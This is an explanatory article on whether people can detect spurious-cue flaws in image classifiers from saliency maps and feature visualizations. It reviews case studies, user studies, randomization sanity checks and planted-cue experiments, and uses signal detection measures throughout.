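# Can people reliably detect model flaws from visual explanations, and how should this be tested?

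## Visual explanations, model flaws and what reliable detection means

A visual explanation is a picture computed from a trained image model and meant to show a person what the model responds to. There are two main kinds. A saliency map, often called a feature attribution map, is a heat map over one input image that scores how much each pixel or region mattered to the model's output. A feature visualization is a synthetic image optimized to strongly activate one unit or output of the model. Both kinds date back to at least 2013, when *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman) presented both for the same network.

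Researchers often recommend visual explanations for debugging. A model can do well in testing while relying on the wrong evidence, for instance by telling wolves from huskies by the snow behind them, and researchers hope that a person who sees the explanation will notice. Experiments are needed to find out whether people do, and the answer depends as much on the viewers as on the models. Most of the experiments date from 2020 to 2023 and used convolutional networks that are small by the standards of 2026. Statistical graphics has an older method for a similar problem, the lineup, in which viewers try to pick one real plot out of a set of decoys.

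### Image classifiers

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "dog" or "bird". The input is a grid of numbers, usually three per pixel, for red, green and blue. In a neural network, these numbers pass through a stack of layers, each made of many computing units. A unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the products and passes on a result, called its activation. The last layer produces one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the prediction.

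A training algorithm runs labelled pictures through the network and adjusts its weights a little at a time so that the right class scores higher. Simonyan and colleagues trained their network this way on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. It was a convolutional network, which means that many of its units apply the same small filter at every position in the image, so the inner layers roughly preserve where things are.

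Training favours any feature that predicts the label. If every bird in the training pictures flies against a blue sky, the sky will predict the label "bird" nearly as well as feathers do.

### How a saliency map is made

Take a photograph that the network classifies as "dog". The plain gradient map of Simonyan and colleagues starts from the dog score. For every number in the image, one asks how fast the dog score would change if that number rose by a tiny amount. These rates of change make up the gradient, and a single backward pass through the network (back-propagation, which training also uses) delivers all of them at once. Each pixel now has three rates, one per colour. The map keeps the largest and ignores its sign, so a pixel with rates of 0.2, −0.7 and 0.1 gets the value 0.7. In symbols, with S for the class score and I(i, j, k) for the value of colour k at pixel (i, j):

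M(i, j) = max over k of |∂S / ∂I(i, j, k)|

If the score were a weighted sum of the pixel values, the size of each weight would show how much its pixel affects the score. A deep network's score is not a weighted sum, but very close to any one image it behaves roughly like one, with the gradient as the weights.

A pixel's gradient describes only the effect of tiny changes to that pixel. The map also drops the gradient's sign, so a pixel can look equally bright whether brightening it would raise or lower the dog score. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) therefore overstates what a large gradient shows when it describes such a pixel as one the network is "looking at".

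Later methods fix particular defects. Plain gradient maps look speckled, so Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (*SmoothGrad*, 2017) averaged the maps from many copies of the image, each with random noise added. They saw little further change beyond about 50 copies.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) addresses a different problem, which is that an input can matter even where its gradient is zero. Suppose an output rises steadily from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, although the input is the whole reason the output is 1. The paper's method, Integrated Gradients, averages the gradients along a straight line from a neutral baseline (for images, a black picture) to the real input, then multiplies this average by the total change in the input. In the example, with a baseline of 0, the average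 is ½ and the change is 2, which gives 1, the full rise in the output. For an image, the pixel values in the map add up to the difference between the score of the image and the score of the baseline.

The method in *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) works at the last convolutional layer rather than on the pixels. Each filter in that layer produces a coarse grid of activations. Grad-CAM weights each grid by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that grid, adds the grids up and keeps the positive part. The result is a blurry patch over the image, only 14 by 14 cells in two of the networks used, but it differs from class to class. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (Bacha and George, 2025) describes another family of methods, including LIME and SHAP, which mask or alter parts of the input and measure how the output changes.

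None of these procedures specifies how to display the values it produces, and the display affects what people see in a map. Smilkov and colleagues noticed that a few pixels tend to have far larger gradients than the rest, so a map can look almost entirely black unless the extreme values are capped. Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, drew Grad-CAM maps as heat maps, contour lines and on-off masks, and asked people whether each map matched the object in the image. The answers varied with the drawing style, and people were more tolerant of a map that spilled over the edges of the object than of one that covered too little of it.

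A saliency map also covers only one image, however it is drawn. If a model relies on a hospital tag in the corner of some X-rays, the map for an X-ray without the tag has no tag to highlight. To spot the flaw, the viewer has to be looking at an X-ray that has one.

### How a feature visualization is made

A feature visualization needs no input photograph. One picks a unit, starts from an image of random noise and computes how the unit's activation would change with each pixel value. Then one changes every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) gives the update as

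x ← x + η · ∂f(x)/∂x

where x is the image, f(x) the activation of the unit and η the step size. It is training turned around: the weights stay fixed and the image changes. Aimed at a class score instead of an inner unit, the procedure yields a picture of, say, "dog" as the network scores it.

According to *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article in the online journal Distill, this procedure fails without added constraints because it produces an image full of noise and fine repeating patterns to which the network responds strongly. Practitioners therefore blur the image between steps, shift and rotate it at random so that only robust patterns survive, or restrict the search to images that a second model scores as natural. The last option gives the most photorealistic pictures, but it may be unclear which parts came from the model under study and which from the second one.

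Even a good picture of what a unit responds to can mislead. *Feature Visualization* describes a unit whose optimized image shows eyes and downward curves, which suggests that it detects the tops of dogs' heads. Further images, optimized to differ from one another, pointed to fur texture instead, and one of the real photographs that activated the unit showed a spoon with a similar colour and texture. Another unit responded to cats, foxes and cars. Someone who saw only one picture of each unit would have misjudged the first and could not have identified everything the second responds to.

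### Where flaws come from

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, sorted the bugs of image classifiers by the point at which they enter.

Some model flaws come from the training data. The most discussed is the spurious cue, an image feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no meaningful connection to the task. Adebayo and colleagues created one by pasting every bird onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The resulting network sorted empty skies from empty bamboo forests with 97% accuracy, which confirmed that it had learned the backgrounds. The other training-data bug they studied was wrong labels, which they created by flipping the labels of 10% of the training pictures. Both are planted flaws, defects that experimenters introduce deliberately so that they know the right answer.

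Other bugs are in the model itself, as when a coding error resets trained weights to their random starting values. Still others arise only when the model is used on images unlike those it was trained on, such as a dog of a breed that is not among its classes. The model itself may then be exactly what its makers intended.

Some of these bugs can be detected without a visual explanation. A network with reset weights gives absurd answers, so anyone who reads its predictions can see that something is wrong. But a network that relies on sky to recognize birds gives correct answers as long as the birds keep appearing against sky. A visual explanation could help people detect this second kind of flaw, which makes the spurious cue the natural test case.

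### Hits, false alarms and base rates

Suppose viewers look at visual explanations of several models, some flawed and some clean, and judge whether each one is flawed. A clean model is a comparison model that someone has checked and found free of the flaw in question. The hit rate is the share of flawed models that viewers call flawed, and the false-alarm rate is the share of clean models that they call flawed.

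Tests of whether people can detect flaws should include clean models as well as flawed ones, and *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) provides a good reason. The study trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three sets of pictures: one with a translucent watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, one with the watermark on half of each, and one with no watermarks. The watermark was a useful clue only in the first set, and the networks trained on that set did get worse once it stopped predicting the class. Yet all five saliency methods highlighted the watermark for all three groups of networks. The watermark's presence in the test image explained more than 45% of the variation in how much importance the maps gave to that area, while whether it had been a useful clue in training explained at most 3%. A viewer who called a network flawed whenever the map highlighted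 the watermark would do very well on the first group and be wrong about the other two.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use for judgements of this kind, combines the two rates. As *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* explains, the theory treats the evidence that reaches an observer as variable, and the observer says "yes" whenever it exceeds some criterion. The criterion can move. A nervous auditor sets it low and collects more hits and more false alarms together. What the auditor cannot change at will is how far apart the evidence from flawed and clean models lies. The measure of this distance is sensitivity:

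d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into standard deviations on the normal curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A viewer with a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 30% has a d′ of 0.842 + 0.524, or about 1.37. A viewer who calls 95% of both the flawed and the clean models flawed has a d′ of zero. With equal numbers of flawed and clean models and no bias toward either answer, a d′ of 1 corresponds to about 69% correct answers and a d′ of 2 to about 84%. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied the same theory to people who must catch inaccurate or unfair outputs of AI systems.

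If a participant in a small experiment judges ten flawed models and catches all ten, z is infinite. The usual remedy is to add 0.5 to each count before computing the rates, which can change d′ considerably. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), one model caught every AI-generated portrait, and the correction lowered its d′ from 5.50 to 3.41.

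Even a respectable d′ can leave most alarms wrong when flaws are rare. Take 100 models of which 10 are flawed, and viewers with the rates above, 80% and 30%. They flag 8 of the 10 flawed models and 27 of the 90 clean ones. That makes 35 alarms, of which 8 are right, or 23%. In general, if p is the share of models that are flawed, H the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are right is

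H·p / (H·p + F·(1 − p))

A model the viewers flag is more than twice as likely to be flawed as one picked at random, and only 2 of the 65 unflagged models are flawed. But someone who discards every flagged model loses 27 good models to remove 8 flawed ones. Stricter viewers with the same d′ might have a hit rate of 50% and a false-alarm rate of about 9%. Then 39% of their flags would be correct, but half of the flawed models would go into use.

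The same arithmetic applies to experimental results. If half the models in a study are flawed, viewers who flag 80% of flawed models and 30% of sound ones are right in 73% of their alarms. The same viewers would be right less often in a setting where one model in ten is flawed, so the 73% does not apply there.

### Noticing, naming and acting

"Detecting a flaw" can mean noticing that something is wrong with a model, identifying what is wrong (for example, that the model relies on the background), or acting on it by rejecting the model, repairing it or overruling its prediction. Studies often mix these tasks. Hit and false-alarm rates directly measure whether people notice a flaw. Testing whether they can identify it also requires a rule for which answers count as correct, since a viewer can call a flawed model flawed for an unrelated reason. Whether a person acts depends on how serious they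 think a mistake would be.

People who notice something wrong in an explanation may still not reject the model. Adebayo and colleagues asked 54 people to act as quality testers and rate whether they would recommend a model for sale, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). For the model with the spurious background, most participants remarked that the saliency map did not highlight the part of the image they had expected. Yet the median ratings were 2, 2 and 3 for the three saliency methods in the study, and some participants still recommended the model. They rejected the models with other bugs much more firmly, mainly because the predicted labels were wrong. That is a sound reason to reject a model, but it is little evidence that the maps helped. Testing whether they help requires an output-only baseline, in which people see the inputs and predictions without any explanation.

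Many user studies ask for none of the three. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated whether a map gave enough information to understand the model's decision and whether it led them to trust the classification. Such ratings have no right answer, so they yield no hit rate. They also may not track understanding. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026), Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues showed people visual explanations of features inside six vision transformers, a more recent type of network, and asked them either to point to where a feature would appear in a new image or to describe it in words. Participants felt most confident about the features of DINOv2, but DINOv2 came last of the six both on how accurately they located features and on how much they agreed about what a feature was.

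## Flaws that practitioners have found with saliency maps

Much of the confidence in visual explanations comes from a few cases, most from 2016 to 2020, in which someone looked at a saliency map and saw that a model was relying on the wrong thing. *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (Viviano, Simpson and colleagues, 2019) questioned the belief, which it described as common, that people can diagnose spurious cues this way. How much a case proves depends mainly on what the viewers already suspected and whether they checked their reading of the map in another way.

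### Wolves, huskies and snow

In the most famous case, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) planted the flaw themselves. For *Why Should I Trust You?*, they picked 20 training photographs so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They then trained a simple classifier on the photographs' activations from an early layer of Google's Inception network. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal looked like.

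The explanation method LIME divides a photograph into patches of similar pixels, greys out random combinations of patches, and records how the classifier's output changes. It then fits a weighted sum to these outputs, with one weight per patch, and shows only the patches that count most in favour of the predicted class. For a husky that the classifier had labelled a wolf, LIME showed patches of snow.

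The viewers were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's predictions and no explanations. The classifier was right on eight and wrong on a husky on snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. Then they saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations and answered again. Three independent evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had mentioned snow or the background.

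| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 (37%) | 3 of 27 (11%) |
| Named snow or background | 12 of 27 (44%) | 25 of 27 (93%) |

The change is large, but its cause is less clear. Every student saw the explanations second, and no comparison group looked at the plain photographs twice. Some students might have worked out the snow's role on a second look, particularly after hearing the same questions again. The "before" column is in effect an output-only baseline, and it is already fairly high because both mistakes reveal the cue. The students also never judged a model without the flaw, so it is unknown how many would have blamed the background there too.

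After seeing the explanations, three students still trusted the classifier but only two failed to name snow, so at least one student named the flaw and trusted the classifier anyway.

### Flaws that nobody had planted

In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) found a flaw that had arisen by accident. They were comparing two classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a neural network and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older type of model. Both recognized horses well. The researchers compared them using layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the class score back through the model and divides it among the input pixels, so that the pixel values add up to the score.

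For a photograph of a horse and rider, the network's map highlighted the horse and rider. The Fisher vector model's map highlighted the lower left corner, which contained a tag naming the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, and it was distinctive of that class. Lapuschkin and colleagues, who specialize in these maps, mention no earlier suspicion about tags. They noticed the flaw because the two models' maps of the same photograph differed.

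The researchers then edited the images. Cutting the tag out of horse photographs greatly lowered the Fisher vector classifier's "horse" score but barely changed the network's. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari switched the classifier's answer from "car" to "horse". These edits establish the flaw without relying on the maps. The researchers called such behaviour "Clever Hans", after a horse that seemed to understand human language. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Hans was reading the questioner's facial expressions and could not answer when he could not see a face.

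The same paper reports a flaw that the researchers initially missed, and such reports are rare in this literature. The neural network whose horse maps looked sensible accepted only square images, so the researchers had padded the photographs at the borders. For aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it to identify them. Lapuschkin and colleagues had inspected maps for all 20 classes by eye without noticing this. They found the flaw only after a program had sorted the maps into groups, and they confirmed it by changing the padding, which strongly affected the network's output.

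DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) suspected a flaw in COVID-19 X-ray models before they looked at saliency maps. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, they noted that many published models learned from data in which all the COVID-19 cases came from one source and all the other X-rays from another, so any difference between the sources predicts the diagnosis perfectly. They trained convolutional networks the same way, taking positive X-rays from a collection of 408 gathered from scientific publications and websites, and negative ones from a collection of 112,120 from a single American hospital. When tested on X-rays from Spain, the networks lost half of their predictive performance.

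DeGrave and colleagues now knew that something was wrong, and used saliency maps to find out what. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted arrows, the edges of the image, the shoulders and the markers that show which side of the patient is which. To test whether the markers affected the network's output, the researchers swapped them between a COVID-19-positive and a COVID-19-negative X-ray, and compared the effect with that of swapping 1,000 random patches of the same size. Putting the positive X-ray's marker on the negative one multiplied the network's odds of COVID-19 by about a million, and only four of the random swaps raised the odds more. Putting the negative X-ray's marker on the positive one lowered the odds by a factor of about 280, and no random swap lowered them as much. Moving the shoulders of a negative X-ray into the top corners, where they tended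 to appear in positive ones, raised the odds about 700-fold.

The maps were useful here because a drop in performance does not reveal its cause, and a model can rely on a shortcut without any drop if the shortcut also exists at the new hospital. DeGrave and colleagues found that differences in how patients were positioned did carry over between their two datasets. But averaging all the X-rays from each source, with no model involved, also made the different markers and borders visible.

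Some shortcuts are not located in any particular part of an image, so a saliency map cannot highlight them. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) reports that in COVIDx, an open collection of COVID-19 X-rays, positive and negative images differed in sharpness and contrast. The researchers found this with networks trained to detect such differences. Ribeiro and colleagues had acknowledged that LIME has a similar limit, since no selection of patches can explain why a model classifies sepia-toned photographs as "retro".

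The evidence is weakest for the claim that a network relied on the dark corners of skin photographs. In *Deep neural network or dermatologist?*, Young, Booth and colleagues (2019) trained 30 networks to tell melanomas from harmless moles and checked a random selection of them for hidden biases. The networks had an average AUC of 85%, meaning that a network scored a randomly chosen melanoma higher than a randomly chosen mole 85% of the time. One network correctly classified a melanoma with 99.9% confidence. Another, with the same AUC, classified a melanoma as a mole with 99.6% confidence, and its maps highlighted the dark corners of the photograph. Young and colleagues concluded that it had learned to use the corners.

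They may be right, but they did not crop or brighten the corners to see whether the answer changed. They did find that the maps changed when they scrambled some of the network's weights. This shows that the maps depend on the network, but not that the corners drove the decision. Clark and colleagues' watermark experiment is a reason for caution, since maps highlighted a watermark even in networks for which it had never been a useful clue. Grad-CAM and a version of SHAP both highlighted the corners, which is slightly stronger evidence than one method alone, but all five methods in the watermark experiment also agreed.

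### Practitioners at work

In all these cases, researchers were examining models for a publication. Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022), in *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, watched 18 machine learning practitioners debug a model in one-hour sessions. The model, a common type of convolutional network called a ResNet, classified ten species of birds, and the researchers had planted several flaws in it. For instance, a cactus appeared in every training picture of a Gila woodpecker and in no others. The practitioners could consult saliency maps, lists of the features the model seemed to use, error tables and notes on what an ornithologist would look for.

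About two-thirds of the participants succeeded. On average they found 3.5 flaws and a way to correct each, and the best found seven. These totals partly reflect prompting, because the researchers discussed four particular failures with participants after letting them explore freely. Participants looked first at the errors visible in the tables. They considered flaws hidden behind correct predictions only when the researchers prompted them or when they came across one while investigating something else.

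One participant looked at a few images and decided that the model relied too much on colour for most species. The participant then took images of other species as confirmation and stopped, without working out which colours and species were affected or looking for other flaws. Balayn and colleagues call this confirmation bias, but a single case doesn't show how common it is. The diagnosis was partly right, because the model did use red to recognize pine grosbeaks, whose females are yellow.

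Related errors were more common. Some participants formed a wrong hypothesis from very few images, never checked it and proposed corrections for a problem that did not exist. Others assumed that any feature the maps highlighted on correctly classified images was a proper one, then dismissed the features highlighted on misclassified images as irrelevant. Only two of the 18 participants asked how the maps were computed, and none considered that the highlighted pixels might be partly noise.

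Such mistakes are easy to make with saliency maps because people usually judge a map by comparing the highlighted area with the area they expect. According to *Saliency Methods are Encoders* (2024), this comparison often leads to confirmation bias. A viewer is satisfied when the map covers the bird, although the model may be responding only to the bird's colour, and quickly finds an explanation if the map covers a branch instead. Editing the image, as in the test that exposed the horse tags, would check these interpretations, but practitioners seldom seem to do it. For *Faulty or Ready?* (2023), Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners about how they would debug an imaginary classifier of rooms. Only three described testing a hypothesis directly, for example by masking part of an image. Most would change the data or the model, retrain the model and see whether the results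 improved.

Many of the practitioners interviewed would not have looked for a hidden flaw. Among those with moderate or long experience of computer vision, 75% discussed searching for non-obvious failures only when the interviewers raised the subject. One said they stopped looking at saliency maps once a model reached 99.9% accuracy. A model that relies on a spurious cue can easily reach that accuracy if the cue also appears in the test data.

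### Misses, false alarms and publication

The horse tags and the X-ray markers show that a person with a saliency map can find a real flaw, but they do not give a hit rate, because nobody knows how many flaws went unseen. Some teams that notice a spurious cue will publish it, while teams that miss one do not know that they have a failure to report. The published cases would therefore all be successes whether 60 or only five out of 100 teams noticed the cue in their model. The aeroplane padding, which viewers missed, is on record only because a second method later revealed it.

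False alarms go unreported for a different reason. A team that sees a suspicious highlight, edits the image and finds that the prediction stays the same has done good work but has little to publish. Careful checking therefore makes each published case more convincing, but it also keeps false alarms out of the literature. Where nobody checks, as with the skin photographs, a false alarm could be published as a discovery.

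Prior suspicion also makes viewers seem better at detecting flaws than they are. Suppose the viewers from the earlier example, who were right in only 23% of their alarms, look only at models that already seem suspect, and nine in ten of these are flawed. Then 96% of their alarms would be right, although their d′ is the same. DeGrave and colleagues were in roughly this position, because they had good reason to expect shortcuts before they computed any maps.

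Results from controlled studies are more mixed than these cases. In *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, Müller (2024) reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps, covering many tasks besides finding flaws. Müller excluded studies without a comparison condition and evaluations that authors carried out themselves, which rules out discoveries like the horse tags. In the included studies, saliency maps sometimes improved people's performance, but they also commonly made no difference or made it worse.

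## Tests of explanations computed without human viewers

Viewers cannot find a flaw in a visual explanation that contains no trace of it. Researchers can check for a trace by computer before they recruit anyone, and these checks take little enough computation to run on hundreds of models. Even when a trace is present, people may overlook it.

### Randomizing the weights or the labels

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests of whether a saliency map depends on the model at all. The first compares the map for a photograph before and after replacing the network's weights with random numbers, which erases what the network learned. If the map reflects that learning, it should change a great deal. The researchers replaced the weights gradually, from the layer that produces the class scores down towards the input. This took 17 steps for Inception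 v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs.

The second test uses a new network trained on shuffled labels, so that a handwritten 7 may be labeled "2". Training continues until the network has memorized more than 95% of these labels. On new pictures it does no better than guessing, so its maps should look different from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

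Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backpropagation, which computes a gradient but discards negative values at each layer on the way back, failed. So did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Guided Backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM map. Both methods' maps hardly changed even when every weight in the network was random. Shuffling the labels changed the Guided Backpropagation maps, but they still highlighted most of the digit, and a viewer could easily have accepted them.

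Both failing methods produce pictures much like those of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained model. Adebayo and colleagues (2018) showed how this can happen in a network with a single convolutional filter. The gradient at a pixel depends on which nearby units are active. The pattern of active units is the same across a uniform patch of sky, so the gradient is too, but the pattern changes at the outline of a bird. Even an untrained filter can therefore trace the bird's outline, which looks like a sensible explanation for the answer "bird".

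Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. After the researchers randomized several blocks of Inception v3, the bird was still recognizable in the map, although the positive and negative values were scrambled. The method multiplies gradients by the input, so whatever the network does, the map is zero where the input is zero, as in the black background of a handwritten digit. When signs were included, the ranking of the pixels lost all resemblance to the original almost as soon as the top layers were random, but much of the resemblance remained when signs were ignored. Whether the method passes therefore depends on whether the display keeps the signs, and many displays drop them.

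### Objections to the randomization tests

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that the weight test disagreed with another common test, which blurs the patches that a map scores highest and measures how far the network's prediction falls. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, Guided Backpropagation clearly beat plain gradients and Integrated Gradients on the blurring test. Its maps pointed to areas that the network needed, even though it had failed the weight test.

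One reason for the disagreement is that the weight test rewards noise. To compare two maps A and B, researchers often use the structural similarity index (SSIM), which they compute patch by patch:

SSIM = (2μ_A·μ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁) × (2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

Here μ is the mean of a patch, σ² its variance, σ_AB the covariance of the two patches, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. Identical maps score 1. If both maps are random noise, the covariance is about zero, and so is the index as long as the variances are large compared with C₂. A low index is a good result in the weight test, so a method that drew fresh noise each time without using the network would get a nearly perfect score. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, which may partly explain the plain gradient's success.

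Binder and colleagues found evidence against another of the test's assumptions, that random weights in the top layers leave little of the original network. In some networks, such as ResNets, connections carry activations past a layer unchanged. When the researchers randomized one layer of a ResNet, the class scores before and after were strongly correlated, so an accurate map should have stayed similar too. Even without such connections, strong activations tend to stay influential. Suppose random weights combine two groups of activations of the same size, one at least ten times as strong as the other. By the paper's formula, when the strong group raises a unit's output, the weak group raises it by more in at most about 3% of cases. Areas that strongly activate the lower layers will therefore still dominate an accurate map.

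Binder and colleagues accept that a map should change when the model does, but they advise using the weight test only as pass or fail, never to rank methods by how much their maps change. Researchers still use it in roughly this way. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) cites the critique and runs the test as one diagnostic among others, reporting that the maps of one of its new methods barely change (a similarity of about 0.99). *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the 2018 tests necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass both and still be useless for the task at hand. This is the main limitation for finding flaws, because a method's maps can change completely when the weights are randomized yet look the same for two trained networks, only one of which relies on a hospital tag.

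### Scoring maps against a planted cue

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) made that comparison directly in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained convolutional networks on three tasks: estimating a child's bone age from a hand X-ray, grading arthritis from a knee X-ray, and recognizing dog breeds. They planted a cue (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) in the training pictures of one class. In the bone-age task, the tag appeared on the X-rays of the "pre-puberty" class.

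Planting a cue does not guarantee that a network will use it, so the researchers measured this with a spurious score. Take images without the cue that the network assigns to some other class, add the cue, and count how many switch to the planted class:

spurious score = P(network predicts the planted class once the cue is added | it predicted another class before)

A network counted as flawed if it scored above 0.85 for a cue, and as clean if it scored below 0.1 for all three cues and every class. If adding the tag to 100 X-rays changes the network's prediction to "pre-puberty" for 90 of them, the network relies on the tag, and no saliency map is needed to show this. But the score works only for cues that someone has already thought of, and saliency maps are meant to reveal the others.

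The researchers used SSIM to compare the maps from the flawed and clean networks. They regarded 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The figures below are for the bone-age task with the tag, and the "ideal map" highlights only the tag.

| Measure | What it compares | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
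| K-SSD (known cue) | Flawed network's map of a tagged X-ray with the ideal map | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| CCM (unknown cue) | Flawed and clean networks' maps of an untagged X-ray | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| FAM (false alarm) | Flawed and clean networks' maps of a tagged X-ray | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| FAM-GT (false alarm) | Clean network's map of a tagged X-ray with the ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

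The Known Spurious Signal Detection measure (K-SSD) is moderate to high for all four methods. If someone suspects the tag, picks an X-ray that has one and asks for the map of the "pre-puberty" score, the map will probably highlight the tag.

The clean networks (bottom row) do not use the tag, yet their maps also resemble the ideal map, with scores from 0.46 to 0.61. For the plain gradient, the flawed networks score 0.65 and the clean ones 0.56, which gives a viewer little basis for telling them apart. In the dog-breed task, the clean networks score higher than the flawed ones, at 0.76 versus 0.71. Part of this resemblance may come from the index itself, which is close to 1 wherever both maps are black. But that would raise the scores in both rows, and false alarms are likely because the gap between the rows is small. Clark and colleagues' watermark experiment, which used different networks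 and a different measure, suggests the same.

Guided Backpropagation has the highest K-SSD, but this is weak evidence that it can detect when a network relies on a tag. It also has the highest scores in the other three rows, so its maps vary the least from network to network, which is consistent with the 2018 tests. A tag has sharp edges, and a method that traces edges will outline the tag whether or not the network uses it.

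The Cause-for-Concern Measure (CCM) simulates a person who doesn't know about the tag and sees only X-rays without one. A high value is bad because the flawed network's maps then look like a clean network's and give no reason for concern. Guided Backpropagation clearly has this problem, with a score of 0.75. The other three methods score 0.35 to 0.39, which is only weak similarity on the researchers' own scale, so the maps do differ. Adebayo and colleagues (2022) nevertheless conclude that the methods give no warning of an unknown cue. They may be right, but these scores are not enough to establish it. Two clean networks that start from different random weights will also produce somewhat different maps, and the paper's tables do not show how different. If their similarity is also about 0.37, the flaw changes the maps no more than a new set of starting weights does. Even if the flaw changes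 them more than that, a practitioner usually has only one model and no clean version to compare it with.

### Why background blur defeated every method

For the blurred background, K-SSD in the bone-age task fell to between 0.13 and 0.21, and it did not exceed 0.35 for any method in any task. The maps failed to show this cue even when the image contained it and the researchers knew where it was. (Another table in the paper's appendix gives much higher figures for blur, 0.49 to 0.92, and the paper does not reconcile the two. Its conclusions follow the lower ones.)

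The 2018 results suggest an explanation. Saliency maps tend to highlight edges, and blurring removes edges, so the maps have least to highlight in the area that carries the cue. A better method might not help much. If a map correctly highlighted the whole background, the viewer would learn that the background mattered, but would still have to guess whether the network was responding to its colour, content or sharpness.

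### A classifier in place of the viewer

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that these measures are hard to interpret. To show this, they made heat maps of pure noise, which contain no information about any network but scored 0.965 on K-SSD, almost as high as the 1.000 of ideal maps. This seems to contradict the finding that noise brings the index close to zero, but the constants in the formula may explain the high score. When the values in both maps are small compared with the constants, the index approaches 1 whatever the maps show.

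Their alternative replaces the viewer with a second classifier, which predicts from a single explanation whether it came from a flawed or a clean network. For each cue, they trained 100 flawed and 100 clean networks to recognize simple shapes. They then trained the classifier on explanations from 70 networks of each kind and tested it on explanations from the other 30. The classifier's accuracy is the Explainer Divergence Score, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The noise maps scored 0.51, as expected.

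The classifier scored well above chance on real maps, made with Integrated Gradients. On dSprites, a collection of flat shapes, it was right 80% of the time when the cue was a small square in a corner, 83% when it was a vertical stripe and 72% when it was faint noise over the whole picture. On 3dshapes, which contains rendered three-dimensional scenes, it was right at least 98% of the time for all three cues. The maps contained information about the noise even though it covered the whole picture and left no particular area to highlight.

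It is less clear whether a person could use this information. The classifier did almost as well on 3dshapes images that did not contain the cue and did not belong to the planted class. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in the maps for these images that would alert a human viewer. When they built ideal maps that highlighted exactly what a network used, the classifier scored only 0.49 on such images, because there was no cue to highlight. With real maps it must have picked up something else, perhaps a side effect of training on pictures with the cue.

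The classifier also learned from labeled examples that an auditor would not have. These were maps from 140 networks, each marked as flawed or not. All the networks were trained on the same task, and all the flawed ones had the same flaw. The paper calls the cue unknown, which is true only in the sense that nobody had named it. An auditor who could train 70 networks with a given flaw would already know what to look for.

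### What a whole family of methods cannot guarantee

The experiments so far tested particular methods on particular networks. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau and colleagues (2022; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024) proved a limit that covers many methods at once. The theorem applies to methods that are complete and linear, as Integrated Gradients and SHAP are. A method is complete if its values add up to the change in the model's output from a baseline, and linear if its map for the sum of two models is the sum of their maps. The theorem also assumes that the models are moderately flexible, as neural networks are.

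Under these assumptions, a person who uses the map to infer how the model behaves, including whether it relies on a spurious feature, may do no better than guessing. For any rule for reading the map, the lowest hit rate across flawed models cannot exceed the highest false-alarm rate across clean models.

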